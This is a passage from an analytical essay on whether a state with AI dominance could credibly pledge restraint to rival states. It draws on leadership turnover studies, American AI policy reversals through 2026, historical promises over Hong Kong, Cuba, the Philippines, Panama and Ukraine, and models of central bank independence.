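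Ending the punishment when the leader leaves is sensible for ordinary agreements, because it doesn't punish a whole population forever for one person's decision. But it weakens the penalty for breaking a pledge of restraint. In the earlier example of lost trust, a permanent punishment worth 18 outweighed a gain of 10. If the punishment ends when the leader leaves and she has four periods left, it is worth about 6.2. She breaks the promise, even if she cares deeply about how her country fares after she leaves, because she expects the next government to get a fresh start.

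Punishing the state for longer would restore the penalty, but it would remove the citizens' reason to replace the offender and the new government's reason to make amends. Allies and rivals could compromise by restoring relations only once a new government had undone the breach.

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth used two survey experiments, one abstract and one about a conflict between the United States and Iran, to test whether people attach reputations to countries or to their leaders. Respondents attached large reputations to countries and moderate ones to individual leaders, and a leader's own reputation mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision. If governments judge as these respondents did, a president who can break a pledge alone will take more of the blame personally and leave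 less of it to the state. Requiring the consent of others might then make a breach harder and also make the country more answerable for it.

Patell and Guest suggest two modest remedies for changing aims. A government can appoint military and political leaders whose careers show a commitment to sovereignty, and it can keep talking to its rivals so that each new set of officials renews the assurance. Leaders' careers are some evidence of how they will act. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam (2014) studied the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004 and found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start armed disputes. But an incoming American president replaces most senior appointees, so appointments reassure rivals mainly about the government that made them.

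### What happens to commitments when leaders change

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied how changes of leader affected whether states kept their military alliances between 1919 and 1989. They compared new leaders who relied on the same social groups as their predecessors with those who relied on different ones, on the theory that a leader's supporters determine much of what she wants from foreign policy. They found that a change in supporting groups made non-democracies more likely to violate their alliances, but found no comparable effect in democracies.

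Mattes, Leeds and Royce Carroll (2015) applied the same distinction to votes in the UN General Assembly between 1946 and 2008. After a change of leader, a country's voting shifted more if the new leader had a different base of support, and again the effect was weaker in democracies. One explanation is that democratic leaders need the agreement of more people, so a new leader has less room to change policy.

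These results suggest counting changes of coalition instead of changes of leader. When a president dies and the vice-president takes over, the risk is probably smaller than after a victory by the opposition. The distinction makes little difference for the United States, where the presidency changed hands seven times between 1989 and 2025 and six of those changes brought in the other party. At a 5% risk each, six such changes would give a total risk of 26.5%.

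Both studies cover leaders who left office for ordinary reasons, including policy failures, so a crisis might have caused both the change of leader and the broken commitment. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by examining 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Economic growth changed after autocrats died but not noticeably after democratic leaders did. They measured growth rather than broken commitments, but the pattern is the same, which makes the two studies' finding about democracies easier to believe.

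A more serious worry is that no data set covers the temptation to break a pledge of restraint. Such a pledge would require a dominant state to leave an enemy alone when it could safely do otherwise. An alliance mostly obliges a state to help a friend, and states tend to sign alliances that they expect to want. A state gives up almost nothing by voting in the General Assembly.

Still, the studies help break the risk of a breach into parts. An analyst could estimate the chance that a succession changes the governing coalition, the chance that the new leader values domination more than what she would lose by pursuing it, and the chance that she could act on it. If the first chance is six in seven, and the other two are guessed at 10% and 60%, the risk per succession is about 5%. That figure depends mostly on the guesses, but they at least give people who disagree specific numbers to argue about.

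### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama lacked the two-thirds Senate support that a treaty needs, so he made the agreement as a political commitment. That March, during the talks, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister replied that revoking it would violate international law.

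The senators had told Iran who might break the deal and how, which is a clearer warning than rivals usually get. Iran signed anyway. It had reason to, since sanctions relief would start within months and it kept enough knowledge and equipment to resume enriching uranium if the other side defaulted. A state that had trusted a dominant power would have no such fallback if that power broke its pledge.

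Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Very little of the cost fell on him. He had never promised anything, his supporters wanted him to leave, and the European governments that objected could not protect their own companies. The French oil company Total, for example, gave up a large Iranian gas project because it could not risk losing access to American finance. The strength of the American financial system let the United States break the agreement and make its allies help enforce the result. (The deal also contained an automatic penalty, but it reimposed UN sanctions on Iran and did nothing to hold the United States in.)

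Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them step by step. Joe Biden, who had been Obama's vice-president, took office in 2021 and tried to revive the deal. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which the Americans said they could not give. Talks stalled in 2022. In the example above, a 25% chance of turning back kept the risk to B below 17%, but the Iranian case suggests that a state can return to restrained leaders without regaining its rivals' trust. In November 2026, AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* listed "the Iran war" among the frustrations that had turned American voters against the Republicans.

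### Leaving Paris twice

The United States has reversed its position on the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change after each of the three changes of president since it joined. Obama joined in 2016 by executive action. Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave. Biden rejoined on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back, in January 2025.

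The terms of the Paris Agreement slowed the first American exit. No country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and the notice period was one year. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and stayed out for 107 days. The second time, only the one-year notice applied, and the United States left again in January 2026.

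The two exits make independence between successions look even less plausible. Each time, anyone who knew which party had won could have predicted the outcome, and much better than from the average risk per succession. If only one party would abandon a pledge, rival states will watch that party's chances of winning instead of averaging over both parties, and they may become frightened during an election campaign.

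Other countries stayed in after the first withdrawal, and a group of American states led by California, New York and Washington promised to keep pursuing the targets. They could do this because states and cities control some of the emissions. A pledge of restraint has no similar backup, because governors don't command the armed forces. A few months outside the agreement did limited harm to the climate, but a dominant state could overthrow a government in that time.

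### American AI pledges since 2023

No government promise about AI made since 2023 is a pledge of restraint, but several have already been through a change of government. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to report safety tests on their most powerful models to the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

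The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department to test advanced models, survived the change of government. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and to assessing foreign models. The new administration wanted to beat China and had a use for an office that could test models for dangerous capabilities, so the office was easier to redirect than to close.

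The same administration has since moved back towards some of what it repealed. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release, apparently because of the risk of cyber-attacks. This should reassure a rival only a little. The policy came back because the government's own interests changed, and if they hadn't, the government would have been free to leave it repealed.

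Promises about military AI have been looser still. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states eventually endorsed it. It isn't legally binding, and China never joined. The most important sentence in the first version was about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the same administration left it out of the version that opened for endorsement that November. A government that loses interest in such a declaration can decline to sign later ones without withdrawing from it. The Biden administration endorsed the joint text at an international summit on military AI in Seoul in 2024, and the Trump administration declined to endorse the one at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

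The promise about nuclear decisions reappeared in November 2024, two months before Biden left office, when he and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement took up only two sentences in the official accounts of the meeting, a very weak form for a promise. Yet the Trump administration has claimed something broader, Bessent's agreement that humans must take part in all military decisions involving AI. Official talks between the two countries on AI fared worse. They stopped in 2024 and resumed only in May 2026, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

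The nuclear principle has plausibly survived because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and keeping the promise takes nothing away from American power. The reporting requirements, which burdened companies that supported the new government's plans, did not survive. A pledge of restraint would seem easy to keep while the state lacked the means to break it, but could become very hard to keep once it had them. The nuclear principle's good record is therefore weak evidence of how such a pledge would fare.

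### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document describes four layers of control: checks on models during training and use, an internal team to make sure the checks work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

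The Accord's wording is weak. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that vets foreign investment in the United States compared it with the agreements his team used to negotiate, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and he points out that nobody could ever prove such a sentence false. The Accord uses "will" only near the end, where the companies commit to meeting regularly and setting standards. Even that may cause legal trouble. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

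Companies made these pledges, so a new president would not change who has to comply, but he could change how much anyone cares whether they do. Biden obtained a more detailed set of voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and his successor still had to ask for new ones. Companies change leaders too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, about six weeks after signing, over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed it to, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

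Nvidia and other companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates for the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies made a softer commitment on board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the end of January. Dates improve on "should" because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one. But the White House has announced no penalty for missing them, and the signatories chose both the dates and the standards.

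### After the November 2026 elections

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to pass any law that Trump opposed.

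In one exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. The law firm expects new bills on both but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus yet on what a law should contain. The leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reporting.

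Some of these would turn parts of the Accord into law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that already contains many of the same principles, is the most likely way to do this. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The Accord states that legislation may make sense "over time".

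These proposals all concern what AI companies do to the public. None of the leading ideas that AP lists is a promise about what the United States would do to other countries. The closest is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to permanently ban superintelligence, which would remove the means of dominance instead of limiting its use.

The parties are closer together on keeping the American lead. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one measure under discussion would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Chinese officials who hoped for a government less intent on staying ahead have little evidence here that an election would bring one in. This doesn't necessarily count against a pledge of restraint, which would leave a state free to lead, but it means rivals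 can't rely on American politics to prevent the dominance they fear.

The elections also left Trump as commander-in-chief. Congress can investigate, refuse money and pass laws over his veto if enough Republicans agree, but he decides how the armed forces use AI until January 2029. If he signed a pledge in 2027, a new president would inherit it within two years. Rival states could start estimating the risk of a breach as soon as candidates for 2028 began to say whether they would keep the pledge.

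## Compare earlier promises made by strong states to weak ones

The breach risks used so far have been guesses or invented figures. History provides a rough check on them, because great powers have often promised weaker peoples some control over their own affairs, and many of those promises are old enough to judge. For each promise, an analyst should record the text, how much stronger the promiser was, how many successions the promise passed through, what happened and why. The analyst should also decide what would count as a breach before looking at the outcome, since governments accused of breaking their word can nearly always argue that they kept it.

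### Hong Kong

Britain's lease on most of Hong Kong's land was due to expire in 1997. In the *Joint Declaration* (1984), Britain agreed to hand over the whole territory, and China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy, its own courts with the power of final judgment, and freedoms of speech, press and assembly. China declared that these policies would "remain unchanged for 50 years", until 2047. Both governments ratified the agreement in 1985 and registered it at the United Nations.

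China could have taken Hong Kong by force at any time, but it came to have less to lose by breaking its promise. In 1984 Britain's economy was larger than China's, but by 2020 China's was more than five times the size of Britain's. Hong Kong's economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's in 1997 and less than 3% in 2020.

The Basic Law, which China wrote as Hong Kong's constitutional statute, left the city to pass its own laws against subversion. The city's government tried in 2003 and gave up after about half a million people marched in protest. In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to the mainland set off months of much larger and sometimes violent protests. On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law on the city without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature.

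Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab set out Britain's objections in the House of Commons the next day, in *Dominic Raab – 2020 Statement on Hong Kong*. He objected that Beijing had made a law that Hong Kong's institutions should have made, that mainland authorities could take over some cases and try them in mainland courts, that the city's chief executive would choose the judges for security cases, and that a new security office would answer to Beijing. He tied each objection to a paragraph of the 1984 Joint Declaration.

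Beijing's account starts with the protests. In its May 2020 decision, the National People's Congress (2020) blamed foreign forces for using Hong Kong to endanger national security. In *Safeguarding national security* (2020), the Hong Kong Department of Justice added that the city had failed for years to pass its own law, so nobody should be surprised that the national legislature had acted. Beijing also holds that national security was never part of the city's autonomy. This is its best legal point, but it is hard to reconcile with the Basic Law, which gave Hong Kong the job of legislating on national security.

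Chinese officials deny that Britain has any standing to complain. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the 1984 Joint Declaration a historical document without "any realistic significance", according to CGTN's *Sino-British Joint Declaration on HK 'no longer has realistic significance'*. A colleague soon conceded that it was still binding but insisted that it gave Britain no right to interfere. The Hong Kong Department of Justice makes the fullest version of the argument in *A correct understanding of Joint Declaration and British Memorandum* (2021), arguing that China's promises were unilateral declarations and that no clause gives Britain rights after the handover. But the same article accuses Britain of breaking its own unilateral declaration about passports, and cites the International Court of Justice to show that such declarations can bind a state. By that reasoning, China's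 declarations are presumably binding too.

London's reading of the text seems to me the stronger one in most respects, but no court has the power to settle the matter. 

The two governments' joint liaison group stopped work at the start of 2000, and the agreement names no arbitrator. Britain has responded mainly by publishing a report every six months and opening a visa route, through which it had granted more than 230,000 visas by September 2025. In October 2026 the Chinese embassy told London to stop publishing the reports, according to Infobae's *Pekín acusa a Londres de injerencia por críticas en informe* (2026).

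Beijing has kept parts of the promise. The UK government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026) accused China of "ongoing non-compliance" but found that the city still had a high degree of autonomy in economic, monetary and financial matters. Chinese companies raise a great deal of money in Hong Kong, which would be harder if the city lost its separate currency and free movement of capital. Beijing still benefited from keeping the economic promises after the political ones had become a nuisance to it.

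China's top leader changed three times between 1984 and 2020, always within the same party. A change of leader explains only part of what happened, because Xi Jinping was already in his eighth year in power when the Hong Kong security law passed, and an earlier attempt to pass one, in 2003, came before he took power.

### Cuba

In April 1898, as the US Congress prepared for war with Spain over Cuba, some members feared that the United States would annex the island. Senator Henry Teller proposed an amendment to prevent this. The text, which the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center reproduces, disclaims any intention to exercise "sovereignty, jurisdiction, or control" over Cuba "except for pacification thereof". Once Cuba was pacified, the United States would leave the island to its people.

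Spain lost within months, and American troops occupied Cuba until 1902. In March 1901, Congress passed the Platt Amendment. Its opening, in Teaching American History's *The Platt Amendment* (1901), presents it as fulfilling the 1898 promise. The president could hand over the island once Cuba had a constitution that accepted limits on its treaties and borrowing, a US right to intervene, and an obligation to provide land for naval stations. The Cuban constitutional convention tried to add its own interpretation, but Washington rejected it. Because the alternative was continued occupation, the convention then accepted the conditions by 16 votes to 11. Leonard Wood, the American general who governed Cuba, privately admitted to Theodore Roosevelt that the amendment left the island little or no independence.

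The United States sent troops back to govern Cuba from 1906 to 1909. It gave up the right to intervene in 1934 but kept the naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

President William McKinley signed both the Teller Amendment of 1898 and the Platt Amendment of 1901, so Congress stripped the promise to Cuba of much of its substance before the presidency had changed hands. In 1898 Teller's supporters could ask for a concession in return for backing the war, but by 1901 the war was over and Cuba had no comparable bargaining power.

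The promise probably still achieved something. Congress made no such promise about Puerto Rico or the Philippines, and the United States annexed both. But American sugar beet growers also had a reason to keep Cuban sugar subject to US tariffs, and the crop mattered in Teller's state of Colorado, so it is hard to tell how much the promise itself did to prevent annexation.

Wording also mattered. Teller's amendment addressed who would govern Cuba but not what the United States might demand before leaving. The sample pledge bans forcing a people to adopt "our laws, institutions or beliefs", which would have covered the Platt conditions, since Cubans had to write them into their constitution.

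### The Philippines

In the Jones Act of 1916, Congress declared that the United States would recognise Philippine independence "as soon as a stable government can be established therein". The United States would decide when that condition was met. In December 1920 President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, told Congress that the Filipinos had met it. His Republican successor, Warren Harding, took office three months later and sent a commission to reassess. The commission, co-led by Leonard Wood, reported that the islands were not ready, though the promise and conditions in the islands had changed little since Wilson's statement. Wood then stayed on as governor-general.

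The American promise of Philippine independence made little progress until the Depression, when it gained support from farmers who wanted to keep out duty-free Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and from trade unions that wanted to keep out Filipino workers. The Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934 served both groups. It set up a self-governing commonwealth for ten years, with independence on the following July 4, and in the meantime limited Filipino immigration to 50 people a year.

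Under US law, the Philippines was due to become independent on 4 July 1946. Japan invaded in 1941 and occupied the islands for about three years, which would have given the United States an excuse to delay. Roosevelt died in 1945, but his successor, Harry Truman, proclaimed independence on the date the law required.

Philippine independence came with conditions, as Cuba's had. Under a US trade act of 1946, the Philippines had to give Americans the same rights as Filipinos to exploit its natural resources, and Congress made larger payments for war damage depend on the country's agreement. Filipinos had to amend their constitution to comply. An agreement in 1947 gave the United States military bases for 99 years. But the Philippines now had its own government, and in 1991 its Senate rejected a new treaty that would have let the bases stay. American forces left the following year.

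### The Panama Canal

Under a treaty of 1903, the United States governed a strip of Panama on either side of the canal and never had to leave. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Panama's ruler, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties to replace it. The *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977* ended American control at noon on 31 December 1999. In the Neutrality Treaty (United Nations Treaty Series), the two countries agreed that the canal would stay permanently neutral.

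Many Americans hated the bargain. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Panama*, critics argued that the United States already had sovereignty there, or everything that mattered about it, and was giving it away. The Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than it needed. Ronald Reagan, who had attacked the idea of a handover in his 1976 campaign for the Republican nomination, became president in 1981.

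Reagan kept the treaty anyway. By then it had been in force for more than a year, and, according to Country Studies, the old Canal Zone government had closed and Panama had taken over legal jurisdiction. Reversing the treaty would have meant conquering territory rather than holding on to it. American military chiefs had also supported the treaties, because the canal was easy to sabotage and they preferred a cooperative Panama. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush invaded Panama to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega, but didn't change the handover timetable. Bill Clinton's administration completed the handover, so the promise lasted through three changes of president.

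The neutrality promise has been less secure. Trump, who had already refused to rule out force, claimed in his January 2025 inaugural address that China was operating the canal and said that the United States was "taking it back". A Panamanian public agency operated the canal, though a Hong Kong company ran ports at both ends. Within months Panama had left China's Belt and Road investment programme and agreed to let American troops train at Panamanian sites. In January 2026 Panama's supreme court annulled the company's port concession.

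The United States did not seize the canal, and its troops came by agreement, which a condition attached to the treaty in 1978 expressly allows. A lawyer could therefore defend much of what it did. But Panama was negotiating with a country that had threatened it, and the United States presented its demands as a defence of the neutrality it had promised to respect.

### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, although Moscow controlled the codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1994), usually known as the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use economic coercion against it, and not to use force against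 it except in self-defence.

The signatories of the Budapest Memorandum promised very little help if one of them broke its word. They would go to the UN Security Council if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, and otherwise they would "consult". The English title uses the word "assurances". American negotiators preferred it because they reserved "guarantees" for allies the United States had a duty to defend. The Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for guarantees, and all three versions are equally authentic.

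Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, after protests had driven out Ukraine's pro-Russian president. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution had created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. The argument has no basis in law, because treaties outlast governments, but it shows that a strong state can use a change of government in a weak one as a pretext for breaking its promises. Putin justified Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 as self-defence.

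Russia's presidency had changed hands three times since 1994, but Putin had held it for most of that period and had signed a treaty in 2003 confirming the land border with Ukraine. Analysts disagree about why he later broke the promise. The political scientist John Mearsheimer blames the West for drawing Ukraine towards NATO, which made Russia feel threatened. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador in Moscow, puts more weight on Putin's fear that democratic uprisings would spread to Russia. On either account, breaking the promise had become more attractive to Putin.

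The United States and Britain signed the same Budapest Memorandum as Russia on the same day, but neither has attacked Ukraine, where they had no territory to gain. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the five cases, and it suggests that the wording mattered much less than what each signatory stood to gain by ignoring it.

### What went with the kept promises

Two of the five cases contain a pair of promises that fared differently, so the table has seven rows.

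| Promise | Fixed date | Domestic supporters | Outside enforcer | Continuing gain from breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1898 | None | Opponents of annexation, beet growers | None | Naval bases, influence | Letter kept, independence limited |
| Philippines, 1916 | None | Mainly Democrats | None | Colony and bases | Unfulfilled for 18 years |
| Philippines, 1934 | Independence in 1946 | Farmers, trade unions | None | Small, since bases were available by agreement | Kept on the day, with conditions |
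| Panama, canal handover, 1977 | End of 1999 | Military chiefs, Carter's allies | None | Small | Kept on the day |
| Panama, neutrality, 1977 | None | Shippers | None | Influence over a key route | Canal not seized, but concessions under threat |
| Hong Kong, 1984 | Expires in 2047 | Businesses, for the economic part | None | Political control | Political part broken, which Beijing denies |
| Ukraine, 1994 | None | No strong group in Russia | None with a duty to act | Territory, influence | Broken in 2014 and 2022 |

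Both promises that the strong state kept on time set a date for handing over territory. Without a date, politicians can argue for decades about whether a government is stable enough to take over. The handover also made later breaches harder, because the strong state no longer held the territory. Hong Kong's date instead marked the end of China's restraint, so Beijing had to keep choosing not to interfere every year until then.

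A pledge of restraint is more like the Hong Kong promise or Panama's neutrality than like a handover, because it requires a state to refrain from something indefinitely, with no completion date. Its designers could still add deliveries with deadlines, such as a deposit abroad by a given year, that rivals could check.

Supporters at home mattered when they gained financially from keeping the promise. American farmers, who competed with Philippine imports, did more to bring about Philippine independence than eighteen years of commitment to it in principle. The column for outside enforcers doesn't help in comparing the cases, because none of them had one. Foreign governments imposed sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2014, but these did not prevent the second invasion in 2022.

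### How far to trust the comparison

Five hand-picked cases are not a random sample. Famous betrayals are easy to remember, while few historians study the promises that strong states quietly keep. With so few cases, a feature can also match the outcomes by luck. If a feature is unrelated to the outcome and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, it has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five. An analyst who tries ten such features, each independent of the others, has about a 27% chance that at least one will match perfectly.

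A fixed date may also show that a government already wants to keep its promise, rather than cause the government to keep it. Congress set a date for Philippine independence in 1934 because powerful Americans wanted to give up the islands, and it refused to set one in 1916, when fewer did. Adding a date to a promise that a government doesn't want to keep may therefore help less than the table suggests.

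The five cases give a crude estimate of breach risk. The strong states changed leaders 20 times between signing a promise and breaking or delivering it, or up to 2025 for Panama's neutrality: three times for Hong Kong, once for Cuba, five times for the Philippines, eight for Panama and three for Ukraine. (The change for Cuba was from McKinley to Theodore Roosevelt, after the Platt Amendment but before the troops left.) China clearly broke its promise on Hong Kong and Russia its promise to Ukraine, which makes two breaches in 20 successions, or 10% per succession. At that rate, the risk of a breach within two successions is 19%, just within the limit for State B in the earlier example.

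That estimate has another problem besides its tiny sample. Neither breach came soon after a new leader took office, and in Cuba the same president signed both the promise and the conditions that undermined it. A rival that watched only elections and successions would have missed all three. The rival should also have watched what the strong state could gain by breaking its promise and whether that state still needed the weak one's goodwill.

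The states that made these promises all had rivals, too. In 1946 the United States wanted goodwill in Asia as its quarrel with the Soviet Union grew, and China in 2020 still had to consider American sanctions. A state with AI dominance would have fewer such worries, so these cases probably make a pledge of restraint look more reliable than it would be. Such a state might also gain less from breaking its pledge, since it might have little use for a naval base or a canal. But it could still want to remove a government it hated or feared, and neither of the promises kept on time required that kind of restraint.

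## Give the pledge to an independent body, as with central banks

China had to decide every year whether to keep leaving Hong Kong alone, and in 2020 it decided not to. A government that doubts its own later choices, or its successors', can delegate the decision to a body that the government of the day cannot easily direct or dismiss. The best-studied example is central banks, which set interest rates and so influence inflation. Economists have explained why delegation might help there, and have spent decades testing whether it does. In the United States, President Trump has been trying since August 2025 to remove a central banker whom the law protects.

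### The inflation problem in numbers

In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Robert Barro and David Gordon turned Kydland and Prescott's argument about inflation into a model simple enough to work by hand. Unions and employers agree wages for the coming year based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and output rises. The government likes the extra jobs but dislikes the inflation.

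Let x be inflation in per cent and xᵉ the inflation that people expected. Society's loss is

L = x²/2 − 4(x − xᵉ)

The 4 is an invented value for society's gain from each point of surprise inflation. The government wants the loss L to be as low as possible, and a negative loss is a gain.

| People expect | Government delivers | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
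| 4 | 0 | 16 |

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps the promise, its loss is 0. But a little inflation does almost no harm and creates extra jobs, so the government does better by raising inflation until the harm from another point would equal the benefit, which happens at 4. Its loss is then 16/2 − 4 × 4 = −8, and this gain of 8 is the temptation to cheat.

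People can make the same calculation, so they expect inflation of 4. The government still chooses 4, because expectations are already fixed and don't affect the harm or benefit of one more point of inflation. Because nobody is surprised, no extra jobs appear, and society is left with inflation and a loss of 8. If the government kept its promise anyway, wages would have risen too much, firms would lay people off, and the loss would be 16. A restrained state whose rivals don't believe its pledge is in a similar position, since it may have to fight a war over a breach it never intended.

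Barro and Gordon hoped that reputation would help. In their version, if a government cheats, people expect inflation of 4 again for one period. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is then 4(1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is the weight it gives to the next period, as in the earlier condition for repeated games. With a d of 0.9, it can promise about 0.2. If a leader has only an even chance of staying in office, d falls to 0.45 and the lowest credible promise rises to about 1.5.

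### An official who dislikes inflation more than the public does

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government instead give the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does, and then not interfere. Suppose she weighs inflation four times as heavily as society. She minimises 4x²/2 − 4(x − xᵉ), so she chooses x = 1. People expect this, so xᵉ = 1 too, and society's loss, measured by its own preferences, is 0.5 instead of 8. She needs no promise or penalty to keep inflation low, because she already prefers to do so.

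Her weakness appears when something goes wrong with the economy. Suppose an oil shortage cuts output by s, and that society also dislikes swings in output. Write y = (x − xᵉ) − s for the change in output that remains after any surprise inflation, and add y²/2 to the loss:

L = x²/2 − 4y + y²/2

An official who shares society's preferences would let inflation rise to soften the shock, but Rogoff's official lets it rise much less. The last two rows of the table assume that good and bad shocks of the given size are equally likely.

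| | Official with society's preferences | Official who weighs inflation four times as heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation | 4 | 1 |
| Inflation after a bad shock of 5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Fall in output after that shock | 2.5 | 4 |
| Average loss, shocks of 5 | 14.25 | 9 |
| Average loss, shocks of 10 | 33 | 34.5 |

With shocks of 5, society still does better with the stricter official, but with shocks of 10 it does worse. When shocks are 5, the ideal official weighs inflation about 2.7 times as heavily as society does, and one who cared only about inflation would produce a loss of 12.5. Rogoff's general result is that the official should be stricter than the public but not infinitely strict.

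Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) proposes that the government keep the right to overrule the central banker but incur a penalty for using it. In ordinary times, overruling her isn't worth the penalty, so she decides freely. In a severe crisis, she knows the government would otherwise overrule her, so she gives way just enough to prevent it. The penalty has to be high enough to deter casual use of the override and low enough that the government would still use it in a disaster.

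### Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, scores the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on sixteen features, including the governor's term, the grounds for dismissing her and the limits on lending to the government. Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries the laws predicted very little, but inflation was higher where governments replaced governors often. A long legal term gives a governor little independence if ministers expect to replace her early.

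Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged inflation of about 3%. Spain and New Zealand, which ranked near the bottom for independence, averaged about 8%. Independence showed no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so the drawback that Rogoff predicted didn't appear. One possible reason is that independent banks also avoided the booms that governments create before elections, which would offset their less flexible response to shocks.

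Sixteen countries are too few to settle much. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 59 studies, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found that journals had favoured results showing an effect of independence on inflation, but that a real effect remained after they corrected for this. In another paper that year, which covered more than 100 countries and let the effect differ between them, they found no general relation between the two. The evidence supports a moderate effect in rich countries whose governments obey their central bank laws, but little beyond that.

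Adam Posen doubted even the moderate effect. In *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993), he argued that organised opposition to inflation produces both the independent bank and the low inflation. Lenders lose when inflation erodes the value of their loans, and where they are politically strong they get a protected central bank and a government that leaves it alone. When Posen added a measure of this opposition to his statistical analysis, independence stopped predicting inflation. His measure was indirect (it included whether banks may also deal in securities, and how many parties sit in parliament), so the test isn't decisive.

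If Posen is right, copying the Federal Reserve's statute isn't enough to make a pledge safe. A state also needs people at home who would lose from a breach and can make trouble, as American farmers did over the Philippines. The board of the AI company OpenAI lacked such backing when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It had full legal power over the company, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

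### Who can dismiss the delegate?

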